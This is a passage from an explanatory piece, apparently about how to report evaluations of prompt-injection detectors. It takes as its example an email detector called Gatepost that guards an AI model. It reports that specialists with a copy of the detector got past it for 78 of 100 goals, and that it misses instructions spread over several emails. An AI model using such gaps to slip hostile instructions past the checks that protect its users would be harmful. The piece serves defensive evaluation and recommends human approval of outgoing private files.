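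| Attackers with their own copy of the detector | Two specialists, with four weeks and $6,000 of computing, achieved 78 of the same 100 goals |
| Check on the attack | The same specialists achieved 96 of the goals against an older detector known to be weak |
| Testers | An outside firm, for a fixed fee plus a bonus for each goal achieved |
| Known failures | Holds back 9% of how-to emails from IT departments (45 of 500). Misses instructions spread over several emails |
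| Not tested | Other languages, longer emails, later versions |

A vendor would naturally advertise the 97%. The specialists' 78 successes don't contradict it, because the 97% is measured per email, while each success is a goal achieved after any number of attempts. Gatepost may have held back hundreds of the specialists' emails before one got through.

A buyer can also use the report to estimate the workload. If a firm receives 100,000 emails a month, 50 of them known attacks, and has the same mix of languages as the test, Gatepost will hold back about 300 innocent emails and 48 or 49 attacks. Only about 14% of the emails it holds back will be attacks. A firm that writes mostly in German can expect nearly twice as many false alarms.

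The attacks took about 70 working days, more than most academic authors could spend. Those authors could still fill in the same rows with smaller numbers, and a reader would see at once that "one author, two days" is weak evidence.

A firm with this report might still buy Gatepost, since it stops nearly all the known attacks. But the firm would know that two specialists could get past the detector most of the time, so it would be wise to have a person approve any private file before the assistant sends it out.
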